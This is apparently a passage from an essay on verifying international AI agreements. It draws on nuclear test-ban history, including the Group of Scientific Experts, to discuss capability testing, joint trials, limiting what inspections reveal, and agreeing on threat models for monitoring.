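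A workable version would require the developer, from a fixed date, to test for named dangers and report its methods, results and known problems. If a test found a danger, the developer would have to take temporary precautions, but could have outside experts check within 30 days whether it was a false alarm. A clean result would count towards approval only after evaluators had found a planted ability in 75 out of 75 altered models, without knowing which models had it. The approval would lapse after a year unless the evaluators had repeated the trial on newer models.

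This would address the developer's reasonable concern, because no untested method could permanently block a model. It would also let the public learn from imperfect tests in the meantime. The developer might still object to the cost or the precautions. Legislators could then debate those objections openly.

### Separating motive from merit

An opponent of an agreement may raise a correct objection. Edward Teller wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, and the physicists around him were right that a large cavity would muffle an explosion. His motive was a reason to check their claims about how well the method could work, but it did not make the physics wrong. A sincere person may also ask for something impossible. An official may want proof that no hidden training run exists, but no one can provide it, and the official's sincerity does not oblige anyone to keep looking.

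The other parties should decide whether to change the agreement based on the merit of a demand. The motive behind it mainly helps them predict whether a change would win the critic over. They should fix a real flaw even if the critic who found it is hostile and will still vote no. When a demand is impossible to meet, they should say so, even to a friendly critic, and offer the best check available.

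Observers also have to consider how often they would mistake a substantive demand for an obstructive one. Suppose 30 of 100 demands are obstructive, and observers using the six questions recognise 80 per cent of them but wrongly suspect 20 per cent of the substantive ones. They would suspect 24 obstructive demands and 14 substantive ones, so about 37 per cent of their suspicions would be wrong. These mistakes might do little harm in private bargaining, but if observers publicly accused everyone whose demand they suspected, they would insult many people who had found real problems.

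Dismissing a real concern can be disastrous. People who wanted inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention were right, since the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Giving in to every demand is also dangerous, because AI companies may build more powerful models during the delay. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm a successful breach would do and how much the risks would grow while the parties waited. If the other parties suspect obstruction, they can still examine the objection, publish their answer and set a date for a decision.

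### The Group of Scientific Experts

Governments can also rely less on guessing each other's motives if they do the technical work together before they negotiate. The most successful example began in the test ban talks. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that seismologists from many countries met in Geneva in July 1973 to discuss how to monitor underground explosions. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete, and they wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments.

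Sweden formally proposed an expert group in April 1976. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) contains the draft terms. The group would design a worldwide network of seismic stations and estimate how well it could detect and identify explosions. Governments, not the group, would decide whether that was good enough for a treaty, and sending experts would not mean that a state accepted the system as adequate. These terms let scientists who disagreed about a test ban work on the same measurements.

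Britain's delegate, for example, told the same meeting that national seismic instruments could not adequately verify a full ban. He thought a test as large as 50 kilotons might escape identification in some circumstances, though he acknowledged that others were unconvinced. He still welcomed the proposal because international cooperation could improve the monitoring of larger explosions. A critic who wanted only to block a ban would have had less reason to support work that might weaken his own argument.

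The Group of Scientific Experts met from 1976 to 1996, with members from both sides of the Cold War. It proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would routinely report basic measurements of every signal and send full recordings of particular events on request. In the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), experts from 30 states agreed that only a full trial, which they had first proposed in 1978, could establish what the network would detect, because calculations alone were not enough. They also reported that the southern hemisphere had too few good stations and that nobody had much experience of sending data from Africa or South America.

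The first worldwide trial, later in 1984, used the communication system that weather services share. A second, in 1991, added full recordings and used experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third ran from 1995 to 2000 and involved over 50 countries. According to Console, its centre in Arlington published bulletins covering 99,212 events and then passed its software to the organisation preparing to implement the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

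When governments began negotiating that treaty in 1994, they had nearly 20 years of shared results to draw on. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators had to take the group's work into account. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna's history of the Norwegian institute that took part throughout, reports that the trials became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty kept Sweden's division of labour. Its secretariat supplies data, and member states judge whether a violation has occurred.

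VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) reports Dahlman's main conclusion that scientists can prepare verification before governments commit to negotiating. VERTIC, a British verification organisation, credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when few governments wanted one. It adds that the group's link to the disarmament conference gave states a framework for investing in stations and trials as well as sending experts to meetings.

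However, the group's history shows that good technical work does not produce political will. Nuclear powers kept testing for most of the group's existence, and a government could have cited the group's unfinished research as a reason not to negotiate. The United Nations adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it has not entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

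Seismologists could also test their methods on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and provided most of the trial data. Nobody hides earthquakes, and seismic waves cross borders without revealing how a weapon works. An AI group would have to stage its own training runs of the kind an agreement would forbid, and the records might expose trade secrets. VERTIC sees a similar difficulty in nuclear disarmament, where experts would have to examine many kinds of sensitive equipment.

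*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. Suitable work had to be unlikely to advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or let one side plant a hidden weakness in shared equipment. The paper cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods. Such research would be safest if two rival countries tested monitoring equipment on models that neither needed to protect.

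Daley also takes the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but warns that two decades would be too long for AI. He wants short cycles of trials that researchers can revise as the technology changes. The trials could start in each country separately or through unofficial exchanges, with chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and government agencies taking part.

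### Limiting what inspections reveal

Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, is that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before a device is used, testers would try to extract secrets from its reports, including by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data. The parties would also limit how long inspectors could store anything.

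Sweden proposed a simple version for chemical weapons at the 1976 meeting. The Soviet Union feared that foreign inspectors watching it destroy its stocks might learn the composition of a secret chemical agent, which could help others make it. Sweden suggested an ordinary toxicity test of the kind used in medical research. Inspectors could confirm that the agent was no longer toxic without learning what it was. The test could not find hidden stocks, but it addressed the Soviet Union's specific objection.

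The Open Skies Treaty, a later agreement on observation flights, also protects the country being observed. According to Bucknall and colleagues, that country can inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution, or supply its own aircraft. It therefore does not have to rely on a promise that the cameras will record no more than they should.

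For AI, Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not yet in a whole monitoring system. Still, measuring leakage would help the parties judge a refusal. If testers showed that a check revealed almost nothing beyond whether a party had complied, a government that rejected it as espionage would have to explain what it feared.

### Making the standard harder to move

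Daley also wants independent testers to examine doubts about monitoring before politicians use them. The testers would disclose their funding, other teams would repeat their work, and all of them would publish confidence intervals as well as headline results. Where the details could help someone cheat, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. Michaels's history of industry-funded science gives good reasons to require funding disclosure and repeat tests. The panel would be harder to arrange, because two states that distrust each other may not trust the same experts.

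Testing works best after the parties have agreed on a threat model, which describes the cheater the checks must catch. It would state the money, time, equipment and help available to the cheater. Daley warns that without a threat model, the advantage goes to whoever can present each imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Once the parties have agreed on one, a critic who thinks of a new evasion has to show that the cheater it describes could carry it out, or argue openly for assuming a stronger cheater. Negotiators could also argue for years about the threat model, so they might start with a moderate one and a severe one, and test against both.

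Joint trials let both sides see the same results. Before a trial begins, the parties should agree on the number of attempts, the pass mark, how to treat unclear results, and what happens if the equipment passes. If a government will not say what it would do after a successful trial, it has not really made its agreement conditional on the trial.

If duties take effect in stages, a weakness in one check doesn't have to delay everything else. States could declare their data centres before they limit training, and developers could report test results before anyone treats a clean result as approval. Baker similarly advises beginning with an incomplete system that governments can strengthen quickly. Governments may stop after the easiest stage, so each stage needs a date or a trial result that starts the next one.

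Regular reviews let parties raise the standard for good reasons, such as more efficient training methods. Between reviews, a party that wanted stricter checks would have to produce tested evidence of a new weakness. The same rule should also let parties lower the standard if monitoring works better than expected.

The parties also need to decide what happens if they cannot agree at the review. If the whole agreement lapses, anyone who wants to end it can do so by refusing to compromise. If the old standard continues, a party that has found a serious flaw in it may have to keep following it, unless the agreement also allows an urgent review or lets that party withdraw after giving notice.
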